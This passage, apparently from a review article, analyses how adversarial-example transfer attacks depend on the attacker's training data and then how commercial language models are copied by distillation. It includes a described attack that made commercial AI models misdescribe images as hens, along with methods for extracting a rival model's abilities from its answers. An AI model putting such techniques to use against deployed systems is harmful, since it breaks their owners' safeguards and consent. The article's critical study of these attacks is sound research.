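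*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) had already separated knowledge of the training data from knowledge of the model. It describes an attacker by four variables: knowledge of the input features (F), of the learning algorithm (A) and of the labelled training examples, or instances (I), and the features the attacker can change, or leverage (L). Suciu and colleagues tested each variable with targeted attacks on an MNIST digit classifier. An attacker with full knowledge of the target succeeded 80% of the time. When the attacker knew only 70% or 80% of the training images, success fell to as little as 19%.

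Suciu and colleagues conclude that attack success drops sharply when the attacker has fewer of the target's images. But the attacker with full knowledge could use the target network itself, while the others had to train a separate one, so the missing images may explain only part of the drop. Richards and colleagues say Suciu's study covers only poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data, but its digit test is an ordinary transfer attack.

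### Splitting the classes and the images

Richards and colleagues varied how many classes the substitute and the target shared and, separately, how many training images of those classes they shared. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class set of reduced-size ImageNet photographs. They trained each model on half of a dataset's classes. With CIFAR-100, for example, each model had 50 classes, and the substitute and target shared between 2 and 50 of them.

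Within the shared classes, the models had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their images in common. Every model trained on the same number of images, so that changing the overlap wouldn't change the amount of training data. This meant using only half of the available images. If two CIFAR-100 models shared all their classes but no images, each would train on a different 250 of the 500 images in every class. With complete overlap, both would train on the same 250.

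The substitute and the target always had the same ResNet architecture. The attacker used projected gradient descent and changed each pixel by at most 0.3. The attack ran for 1,000 steps, although 100 were usually enough. The measure of success was the fall in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes.

The researchers drew the classes and images at random, ran every combination five times and averaged the results. Running all 25 combinations once on CIFAR-100 required training 50 new models.

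### Correlations with shared classes and shared images

The table shows how attack success correlates with training-data overlap and with class overlap on each dataset, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation and −1 a perfect negative one. If more overlap always helped the attacker, every coefficient would be positive.

| Dataset | Classes in the full dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared images |
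|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack did better with no shared images than with complete overlap. On CIFAR-100, it did better with fewer shared classes. Success also varied irregularly within datasets. On Mini-ImageNet, it reached 35% with half of the classes and 75% of the images shared, higher than at any neighbouring setting. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for these patterns and conclude that neither attackers nor defenders can easily predict success from overlap.

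Some of the coefficients are probably too weak to need an explanation. With 25 combinations, a coefficient between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The negative coefficient for CIFAR-100 is in that range, and the one for CIFAR-10 is borderline. However, Richards and colleagues consider the CIFAR-100 effect too large for variation between runs to explain.

Sharing training images mattered a great deal on the two datasets with 100 classes and little, if at all, on the two with ten. The number of images per class is a likely reason. Under this design, a CIFAR-10 model trains on thousands of images of each class, so models trained on two different random sets probably learn much the same thing. A CIFAR-100 model has only a few hundred per class, so the particular images may have more effect on what it learns. For transfer attacks, fresh in-distribution images seem to be about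 as good as the target's own when there are many per class, but clearly worse when there are few.

Results also varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes, on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. Richards and colleagues assume that the attacker has only one chance, since a failed attack would alert the defender. The variation matters to such an attacker because a single attempt may do much worse than average. Part of the variation comes from the test sets, however. With two shared CIFAR-100 classes, the test set has 200 images from two randomly chosen classes, compared with 5,000 images when 50 classes are shared.

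### Adversarial training and masked classes

Adversarial training is a standard defence in which a model trains on adversarial examples to learn to resist them. Richards and colleagues applied it to both the substitute and the target. On Mini-ImageNet, these targets were up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, although the researchers had expected the training to protect them. The loss in accuracy tended to be larger when the models shared fewer classes (a correlation of −0.55), and it was almost unrelated to the number of shared images (0.01).

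The researchers suggest that the defence overfits. A target learns to resist adversarial examples made from its own classes and data, and a substitute trained on other classes produces different ones. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and the hardened targets lost less accuracy to the attack than the standard ones did, so much of the shortfall may predate the attack. The researchers also hardened both models at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a weaker target from that of a more effective substitute.

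To make results more predictable, they changed the attack so that it relied less on any one class. An ordinary attack may push a picture of one dog breed towards another, which is useless if the target has no class for the second breed. At each step, the new version hides a random selection of the substitute's classes and calculates how to change the image. It does this for 100 random selections and averages the results.

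With this change, the number of shared classes had almost no effect on success, and success rose steadily with the proportion of shared images on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. An attacker or defender could then test only the worst case, with few shared classes and no shared images, and treat the result as a lower bound on success. A partial check on the full ImageNet dataset showed the same general trend, but each setting had only one run.

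### Shared images and a shared distribution

The "no overlap" setting still favors the attacker, because random halves of one dataset have the same distribution. The experiment therefore measures how much the attacker gains from having the target's training images, but not from having other images from the same source. A hospital patient who photographed volunteers at home to build a substitute for the hospital's pain detector would face a much larger mismatch between their data and the hospital's.

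The limit on changes to the image was also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 is almost five times 16/255, the largest limit used in several later tests on photographs. Changes of that size are plainly visible, and differences between substitutes that would appear with smaller changes may not appear with them.

Wearable sensors provide a better test of transfer between different data distributions. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) trained networks to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from 2.56 seconds of accelerometer readings. They tested whether adversarial examples transferred between models trained on data from different people, from sensors in different positions on the body, and from separately collected datasets.

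When only the people differed, untargeted attacks transferred well but targeted attacks failed on all three datasets. Body position gave mixed results:

| Substitute's sensor | Target's sensor | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Left ankle | 0% to 40% | Almost 0% |
| Right wrist | Chest | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
| Left ankle | Right wrist | Up to 98% | 0% |

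Sah and Ghasemzadeh think attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together on the body. The targeted results fit this, but the 98% success rate of untargeted attacks between the ankle and wrist does not.

The attacker in these tests may also have had more of the target's data than the descriptions suggest. The ankle model classified only 18.75% of unaltered chest readings correctly. If the attacker had altered chest readings, the ankle model would have misclassified most of them even without the alterations, and the attack's success rate could hardly have stayed below 40%. The altered readings therefore probably came from the ankle sensor, which would mean that only the substitute's training data was mismatched.

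The comparison between datasets uses UCI (30 people with a smartphone at the waist), MHEALTH (10 people with the three sensors above) and Daily Log (7 people who carried a phone and watch during their ordinary day). The datasets share four activities and differ in the rest, so their classes also overlap only partly. The table gives the success of untargeted attacks using the fast gradient sign method, on readings that range from −1 to 1.

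| Largest change to a reading | UCI substitute, success on itself | Success on MHEALTH target | Daily Log substitute, success on itself | Success on UCI target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.09% | 0.11% | 69.53% | 11.80% |
| 0.25 | 84.15% | 0.85% | 91.92% | 27.88% |
| 0.5 | 87.65% | 11.96% | 94.42% | 51.20% |
| 0.9 | 89.74% | 36.15% | 90.84% | 82.52% |

Adversarial examples with small changes usually fooled the substitute, but almost none transferred from UCI to MHEALTH. Success rose only when the changes became very large. A change of 0.9 is 45% of the range of readings, and random noise of that size might also fool the target fairly often. No targeted examples transferred from UCI to MHEALTH, and at most 11.51% transferred from Daily Log to UCI.

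This decline is much steeper than any Richards and colleagues found by removing shared images. The comparison is loose, because accelerometer readings differ from photographs and the separate datasets differ in people, devices, sensor positions and processing all at once. Still, it suggests that an attacker loses far more by using a different source of data than by using different samples from the same source.

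### Targets trained on altered images

Matching a target's training data more closely does not always improve transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained targets on CIFAR-10 data modified in four ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, Cutout blanks out part of an image, and label smoothing makes the labels less certain without changing the images. They also trained targets on adversarial examples with smaller or larger changes.

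They then compared ResNet-18 substitutes trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 with ones trained in the same way as the VGG-16 targets.

| How the target was trained | Untargeted success, ordinary substitute | Untargeted success, matched substitute |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.49% | 54.57% |
| Cutout | 76.33% | 79.11% |
| Label smoothing | 72.34% | 46.66% |
| Mixup | 69.25% | 54.43% |
| Adversarial training, smaller changes | 51.33% | 76.96% |
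| Adversarial training, larger changes | 22.49% | 69.56% |

Matching the target's training made transfer much worse in three cases. It helped a little with Cutout and a great deal with adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by two properties of the substitute. Its gradients should point in similar directions to the target's, and they should be smooth, meaning they change little between an image and slightly altered versions of it. The matched Mixup substitute had gradients closer to the target's than the ordinary substitute did, yet its attacks transferred less often. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Mixup usually made models' gradients less smooth, which may have cancelled the benefit of their being closer to the target's.

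A substitute trained on ordinary images with two methods that improve smoothness scored 94.49% to 97.57% against the first four targets, higher than either kind of substitute in the table. The attacker did not need to know how the target's developers had altered their images.

However, these targets were all trained on the same underlying photographs. The results therefore show how transfer changes when one dataset is treated in different ways, not what would happen if the target's developers had taken their own pictures.

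### Random weights and robust substitutes

Even when the attacker's model and the target share all their training data, whether an adversarial example transfers depends a good deal on chance. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, gave the attacker the target's training data, architecture and training method, so that only the random starting weights differed. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images and tested every example on 100 targets. On average, an untargeted example fooled 8% of the targets and a targeted one fooled 2%. On CIFAR-10, with 100 source images, the averages were 36% and 23%.

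The low MNIST success rates support the doubt about the FAIL digit test. An attacker who has all of the training images can still fail most of the time, so a low success rate with only 70% or 80% of the images may not be caused by the missing ones.

Katzir and Elovici also compared two CIFAR-10 substitutes that differed only in their starting weights. In 80% of untargeted attempts, the examples from both substitutes had the same result, usually because both failed. Excluding the examples that fooled no target reduced agreement to 27%. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular example will work, and that defenders can probably disregard transfer attacks where the attacker has much to lose from failure.

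That conclusion depends heavily on the kind of attack they used. Its examples lie just beyond the substitute's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary in the target is enough to make them fail. When Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 substitute fooled targets with other architectures 90.6% to 98.6% of the time. Transfer was also partly predictable in the MNIST test, since examples made from the same image had similar success rates, while rates differed widely between images.

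How the attacker trains the substitute can matter more than the random weights. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network architectures on adversarial examples and compared them with standard versions. Their main transfer test used four small substitutes to attack eight larger targets, changing 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

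| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Replacing standard substitutes with adversarially trained ones lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained targets by 35 points. Adversarial training protected the targets against standard substitutes but left them most exposed to attackers who had also used it. Awad and colleagues think adversarial training leads different models to rely on the same recognisable parts of an object, such as a bird's head and legs.

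This result suggests another explanation for the surprising effect of adversarial training in the overlap experiments. Richards and colleagues adversarially trained the attacker's model as well as the defender's, which may have strengthened the attack.

Awad and colleagues used adversarial training with changes of only 2/255. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that mild adversarial training makes a better substitute, and that heavy training removes some or all of the benefit. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, mild training raised untargeted success rates against four targets from 44.1–81.4% to 95.7–98.8%.

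Zhang and colleagues also tested their ImageNette substitutes on three commercial image-recognition services, whose training data and full class lists outsiders normally do not know. An ordinary substitute fooled Amazon's service 13.4% of the time, Baidu's 53.8% and Alibaba's 52.2%. A substitute trained for smoothness raised these rates to 28.4%, 63.8% and 93.4%, with the same limit on image changes and no knowledge of the companies' data. The companies' training data may have overlapped with ImageNette to different degrees, but the test cannot separate the effect of overlap from the effect of differences between the models.

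## Transfer attacks built without the target's training data

Richards and colleagues tested models that shared no training images, but they drew both training sets from the same dataset. Other researchers have tried to avoid the target's dataset altogether, giving the attacker a handful of images, data on a different subject, or new pictures from the web. Some recent attackers used a public image encoder that others had trained on billions of pictures. In many of these experiments, the attacker still benefited from the target's data in some other way, usually through a pretrained model.

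### Twenty images and no queries

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, assume an attacker who cannot query the target and has neither its training set nor any model trained on a large dataset. The attacker has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the ones to be altered.

An ordinary classifier learns little from 20 images because a network with millions of parameters can fit them perfectly by relying on their accidental details. The classifiers Li and colleagues trained this way soon fitted the training images but correctly classified only 63.65% (ResNet) and 68.49% (VGG) of new images from the same two classes, where guessing would score 50%. Standard remedies for overfitting helped only a little.

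They trained auto-encoders instead, which compress an image into a code and rebuild an image from it. Such networks can learn about the structure of images from very few examples, but a plain auto-encoder has no reason to tell one class from another. Li and colleagues therefore gave it harder tasks. One was to turn rotated images upright, and another was to reassemble images cut into four shuffled tiles. The most successful task was to produce the same chosen picture, or prototype, for every image in a class. If A(x) is the network's output and x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾ are the prototypes of the two classes, training minimises

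$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert A(x_i)-x^{(y_i)}\big\rVert^2 .$$

For example, given images of ten cats and ten dogs, the network has to turn every cat image into one particular cat image and every dog image into one particular dog image, so it has to recognise which class each image belongs to. These networks classified 73.12% of new images correctly.

The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 altered photographs, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. The largest change to a pixel was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

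| Substitute | Training images | Targets' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 20 | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder, shuffled tiles | 20 | 46.04% |
| Auto-encoder, rotated images | 20 | 45.35% |
| Auto-encoder, one pair of prototypes | 20 | 33.94% |
| Auto-encoder, 20 pairs of prototypes | 20 | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

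The best auto-encoder outperformed the substitute trained on ImageNet, the targets' own dataset, against seven of the eight targets. Part of its lead may come from the attack method, because Li and colleagues refined the auto-encoders' adversarial examples with a second procedure that improves transfer, but they describe only the basic iterative attack for the ImageNet substitute.

The large permitted change also hides differences between substitutes. Li and colleagues attacked a commercial service that recognises celebrities, using auto-encoders trained on ten photographs of two people. With changes of up to 0.1, the service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, compared with 14.29% for a substitute trained on millions of faces. With changes of up to 0.08, accuracy fell to 33.67% and 21.85% respectively, which widened the gap from about 1 percentage point to about 12.

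The 20 images for each ImageNet test came from ImageNet's validation set. The attacker's data was therefore in-distribution, so the experiment shows that a transfer attack can work with very little data, but not that it can work with mismatched data. The attack also takes more computing time, because each new set of images needs its own substitute, while one ImageNet classifier can be reused for any number of attacks.

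### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) used plenty of training images, but of different subjects from the test images. They trained a generator, a network that takes an image and returns a slightly altered version, to fool a fixed classifier that served as the substitute. Once trained, the generator can alter any image in a single pass. They trained it on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, and tested it on ImageNet photographs.

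The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to about 99%. In those tests, the attacker had no ImageNet photographs and trained the generator on other images, but did so against a fixed classifier trained on all of ImageNet. For example, a generator trained on paintings against the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 changed the predictions of VGG-19, a closely related network, on 98.97% of photographs, but changed those of ResNet-152 on only 47.90%.

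Naseer and colleagues ran a stricter test using CheXNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the fixed classifier. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs on which each target's prediction changed. The limit was 10/255, or about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator's training images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise added to photographs) | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
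| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

Attacks built with only X-rays and an X-ray classifier beat random noise by less than 4 percentage points against ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Paintings and comics worked better, perhaps because they are more varied than X-rays and look more like photographs. Naseer and colleagues report success rates of about 88% and 72% for this setting in their conclusion, but those figures are for pixel changes of up to 32/255. Random noise of that size changed 61.07% of VGG-19's predictions and 39.90% to 47.21% of the predictions of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

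Even in the strict test, ImageNet may have helped the attacker. CheXNet's developers initialized the network with ImageNet weights and then trained it on X-rays, so it may have kept some features that ImageNet classifiers use.

### From ImageNet to unfamiliar subjects

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who has the public ImageNet dataset and public classifiers trained on it, but knows nothing about the target's subject. The seven target datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (a similar collection of small photographs), SVHN house numbers, and one dataset each for classifying bird species, car models and aircraft types.

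The final layers of an ImageNet classifier are specific to its 1,000 classes, which a target for house numbers or aircraft doesn't share. Earlier layers detect more general features, such as textures and simple shapes. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a generator G to disrupt the features h(x) in a middle layer, without regard to the predicted class:

$$\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\cos\big(h(G(x)),\,h(x)\big).$$

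Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. In tests of different layers, early and middle layers generally worked better against models for other subjects, and deep layers worked better against other ImageNet models.

The table compares the basic method's results for three groups of targets, with changes of up to 10/255. The first row averages the results for six ImageNet classifiers, excluding the one used as the substitute.

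| Targets | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, VGG-16 substitute | Accuracy, DenseNet-169 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet classifiers | 74% to 75% | 28.7% | 13.0% |
| Birds, cars and aircraft | 90.85% | 51.07% | 29.23% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN | 85.42% | 59.94% | 66.73% |

With both substitutes, the attack did the most damage to targets trained on ImageNet and the least to the group of small-image targets. The group of bird and car classifiers may have fallen in between because of pretraining. Developers usually build such classifiers by fine-tuning a network already trained on ImageNet, so these targets probably shared features with the substitute. The small-image targets also differ from ImageNet in resolution, and results within that group varied widely. With the VGG-16 substitute, accuracy fell from 74.27% to 22.47% on CIFAR-100, but only from 96.03% to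 90.44% on house numbers.

The results for CIFAR-100 and for birds, cars and aircraft show that untargeted attacks can transfer between models that solve different tasks. The attack only has to disrupt features that both models use, whatever classes the target assigns. Zheng and colleagues describe transfer more narrowly, saying that adversarial examples transfer between different architectures as long as both models solve the same task.

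Matching the target's images more closely still improved the attack. ImageNet photographs differ from the other datasets in average brightness and contrast, so Zhang and colleagues randomly varied both during training. This lowered the average accuracy of the small-image targets by a further 1.6 to 3.9 points, depending on the substitute.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the attack needs a large dataset. A generator trained on 5,794 bird photographs against a bird classifier left the CIFAR-10 target with 82.62% accuracy, while generators trained on ImageNet left it with 57.38% to 72.02%. However, the bird generator lowered the average accuracy of ImageNet classifiers from 74.17% to 44.15%, which is hard to explain if the attack needs a large dataset. If the bird classifier had started from ImageNet weights, the attacker was again using features learned from the targets' training data.

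### New images collected under ImageNet's labels

An attacker who knows what the target recognises can search the web for suitable pictures. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, downloaded about 2 million images from Flickr, Google and similar sites by searching for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They wanted to test transfer attacks without the usual advantages. In nearly all of the 18 earlier attacks they list, the substitute and the target shared both training data and labels, which they argue makes the attacks look more dangerous than they are.

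Jalwana and colleagues used only a small part of the collection in their experiments. They chose 25 categories, including tanks, police vans, gorillas and koalas, and removed irrelevant pictures by hand, which cut the data by about a quarter. They trained substitutes on about 1,000 images per class. Some substitutes separated one class from everything else, and others had 14 or 25 classes. Ten of the 25 categories were not among the targets' classes.

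Jalwana and colleagues trained a generator to fool several substitutes at once, then tested its perturbations on six of the categories against three classifiers trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they repeated the attack with substitutes that were also trained on ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes. The table shows the drop in the targets' accuracy, in percent, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack.

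| Substitutes used together | New images, 2 classes | New images, 14 classes | New images, 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 | Not reported | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Not reported | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

Substitutes with 25 classes, trained without any of the target's images, were 81% to 93% as effective as substitutes trained on ImageNet. The gap ranged from 3.9 points for the first combination to 13.8 for the last.

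With everything else equal, the effect of sharing the target's images is probably smaller than the gaps in the table suggest, because the ImageNet substitutes also had 40 times as many classes and far more training images. More classes usually helped the attacker, although the last combination did better with 14 classes than with 25.

However, the new images were closer to ImageNet than most attackers' data would be to a private dataset. They had mostly the same labels and, like ImageNet's images, came from the web. The experiment is a good test of an attacker who knows the target's classes and can find pictures of them online, but a much weaker test of attacks on a target trained on medical scans or a company's internal photographs.

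Jalwana and colleagues also tested the reverse, using ImageNet classifiers as substitutes to attack models trained on the new images. They took the results to show that attacks transfer better when the two models have closer numbers of classes. The evidence is mixed, because the first combination lowered accuracy by 43.87 with 14 classes but only 27.31 with 25, while the other two lowered it more with 25.

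In a further test, the attacker could query the target for labels, as in the 2016 attack. With two-class substitutes and 10,000 images per class chosen to lie near the target's decision boundaries, the attack improved by only 5.1 points. Increasing the number of classes from 2 to 25, without any queries, had improved the first combination by 20.3 points.

### Public encoders as substitutes

Many image systems now start from a public encoder, a pretrained network that converts an image into a list of features that other software can use. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes that an attacker can download the encoder on which a target is built but doesn't know the target's task or data. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) designs a defence under the same assumption. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream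 Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) showed that perturbations aimed at the encoder disrupted image classification, captioning, search, depth estimation and the outlining of objects.

Such an attacker needs no task data because part of the target is public. They are in a much stronger position than an attacker with an unrelated substitute model, and closer to one who knows some of the target's weights.

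The attack that Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* does not require the target to contain the public encoder. Their only substitute model was a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best, so the attacker needs the names of the target's classes but no training images from the target's dataset. The attack is targeted, meaning that it aims for a class the attacker chooses, and it produces a single perturbation that can be added to any picture.

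The table gives average success rates against ImageNet classifiers for this attack and three earlier ones. The earlier attacks normally use a substitute trained on ImageNet, and Xu and colleagues also tried them with CLIP.

| Attack | ResNet-50 substitute trained on ImageNet | CLIP substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 11.2% |
| CGNC | 66.9% | 28.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Not reported | 69.7% |

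The earlier attacks succeeded less than half as often without a substitute trained on the target's dataset. Some of the drop may have come from using CLIP in methods designed for ordinary classifiers. The new attack did as well with CLIP as the best earlier attack did with a substitute trained on ImageNet, so the right method can make up for the change of substitute.

Much of the attack's success came from knowing the full list of class names, which partly replaced the training images used in other attacks. When Xu and colleagues used only the name of the target class, success against four types of ImageNet classifier fell from between 63% and 85% to between 14% and 25%. Rewording every name, for example by replacing "truck" with "heavy-duty lorry", lowered success by no more than about 5 percentage points.

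The headline success rates again depend on large changes to the images. Xu and colleagues normally allowed changes of up to 32/255, which volunteers could usually see. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time at that limit and 71.1% of the time at 16/255.

They used the smaller limit to attack three commercial models that newer ones have since replaced, trying to make them describe photographs as showing a hen. They report success rates of 80% for Claude 3.5, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o, including answers that mentioned both the hen and the real subject. The models named only the hen in 52%, 34% and 16% of cases, respectively. Earlier attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on these three models.

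Other public encoders also worked, but their average success on ImageNet was lower, at 65.0% for ImageBind and 51.5% for SigLIP. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), the attacker selects the most suitable encoders at each step from a pool of many public CLIP encoders, and transfer improves as the pool grows.

These attacks can hardly be described as working without the target's kind of data. Xu and colleagues removed ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the pictures they used to create the perturbation, but not from CLIP's training data. Those two billion captioned pictures from the web almost certainly include many hens, and probably some of the photographs in ImageNet, which also came from the web. The targets' exact training images may not matter much, since CLIP can recognise most of ImageNet's classes without further training.

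The attack might be less effective against a target that classifies unusual subjects. Xu and colleagues report that when CLIP did not recognise a class name, four example pictures per class could replace the names, with success rates above 90%. But CLIP's encoder still has to represent the pictures well enough to tell the classes apart, which is less likely for specialised scans than for everyday objects.

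## Copying commercial language models from their answers

The attackers who used CLIP to fool image classifiers started from a public model that others had trained on billions of pictures. A company that copies a commercial language model starts from a similar position. It usually has a capable language model already and wants to improve it with a rival's answers. The usual method is distillation:

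1. The attacker collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The target model answers them, and the attacker records the answers.
3. The attacker continues training a substitute model so that it becomes more likely to write those answers itself.

Papers on distillation call the target the teacher and the substitute the student. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation becomes extraction when the target belongs to someone else who has not consented.

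### What an answer contains

A language model writes one token at a time. If x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the target's answer and q is the substitute's probability for the next token, training minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This is the hard-label loss from the image experiments, applied to every token. A hard label from a ten-class image classifier carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. A 500-token answer supplies 500 labels, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Many of these labels are easy to predict and add little information, but in a worked solution the others show how to break a problem into steps.

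Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured how much the steps matter. The target was Qwen3-14B, a public model with 14 billion parameters, and the substitute was a smaller public model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The substitute trained on the target's answers to 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. It then solved 67.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When Jiang removed the steps from the training answers and left only the final results, the score fell to 31.4%. Programming scores did not fall, probably because a program already contains the steps.

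The drop may exaggerate what the substitute learned from the working. Qwen's developers report that the same starting model scored 75.5% on the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, so it could probably solve most of these problems before the experiment. Training on results alone may mainly have led it to skip the working. Jiang also replaced 30% of the target's answers with deliberately wrong ones, and the mathematics and programming scores barely changed, which also suggests that the model had much of this ability from the start.

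"In-distribution" also has a different meaning for language models. An image classifier has one task, and its training images define the distribution. A commercial language model accepts any text, and nobody needs to copy all of its behaviour. The attacker decides which part to copy by choosing the prompts, so the relevant measure is how closely the prompts match the work that the substitute will do. The argument that an attacker gains only cheap labels is also weaker here, because paying experts to write thousands of worked solutions costs far more than paying people to label photographs.

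### Broad and narrow imitation in 2023

Soon after ChatGPT's release, several groups fine-tuned small public models on its answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined these reports in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

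The substitutes did much worse on tests with checkable answers. One was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, on which ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. The broad data was more than 100,000 ChatGPT responses from public sources, on whatever people had asked about. The narrow data was about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions after seeing examples from a seed set of ten.

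| Starting model | Score before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Broad imitation made both models worse, despite using many times more examples. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that broad imitation copies ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and that raters who did not check the facts missed the difference. Narrow data may have helped partly by teaching the model the format of short factual answers. Still, the result resembles those for image classifiers, where a few thousand well-matched images improved the copy more than a much larger number of poorly matched ones.

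"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) recommended that developers of open models improve their base models instead of imitating commercial ones. That advice suited the models of 2023, which had learned far less from pretraining than the models attackers start from now.

### Distilled reasoning models since 2025

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and training on that working has produced much larger gains. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned several public models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its own reasoning model, R1, and published the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8%. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement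 learning, rewarding correct answers without showing it any of R1's output.

DeepSeek distilled its own model, with full access to the reasoning and no limit on queries. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, had only outside access to the Google Gemini model they distilled. They recorded its reasoning and answers for 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They trained the substitute on these, starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

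| Training data | AIME 2024 problems solved (of 30) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 84.0% |
| 1,000 random questions | 11 | 90.6% |
| 1,000 chosen questions | 15 | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 questions | 16 | 92.8% |

Training on 1,000 well-chosen questions worked about as well as training on all 59,000. The AIME differences come from only a few problems, so some of them could be due to chance. On the larger test, randomly chosen questions gave most of the gain, and choosing them carefully added another 2.4 points.

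These results are consistent with the 2023 findings. Both the prompts and the tests were mostly mathematics, so this was narrow imitation, and the starting models were much stronger. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics that was not already in a 32-billion-parameter model's training data. The examples more likely led the model to write longer, more careful solutions using mathematics it had already learned.

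Google later stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning. The Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that the likely reason was fear of distillation.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The table gives Anthropic's account of each campaign.

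| Company | Exchanges | Capabilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
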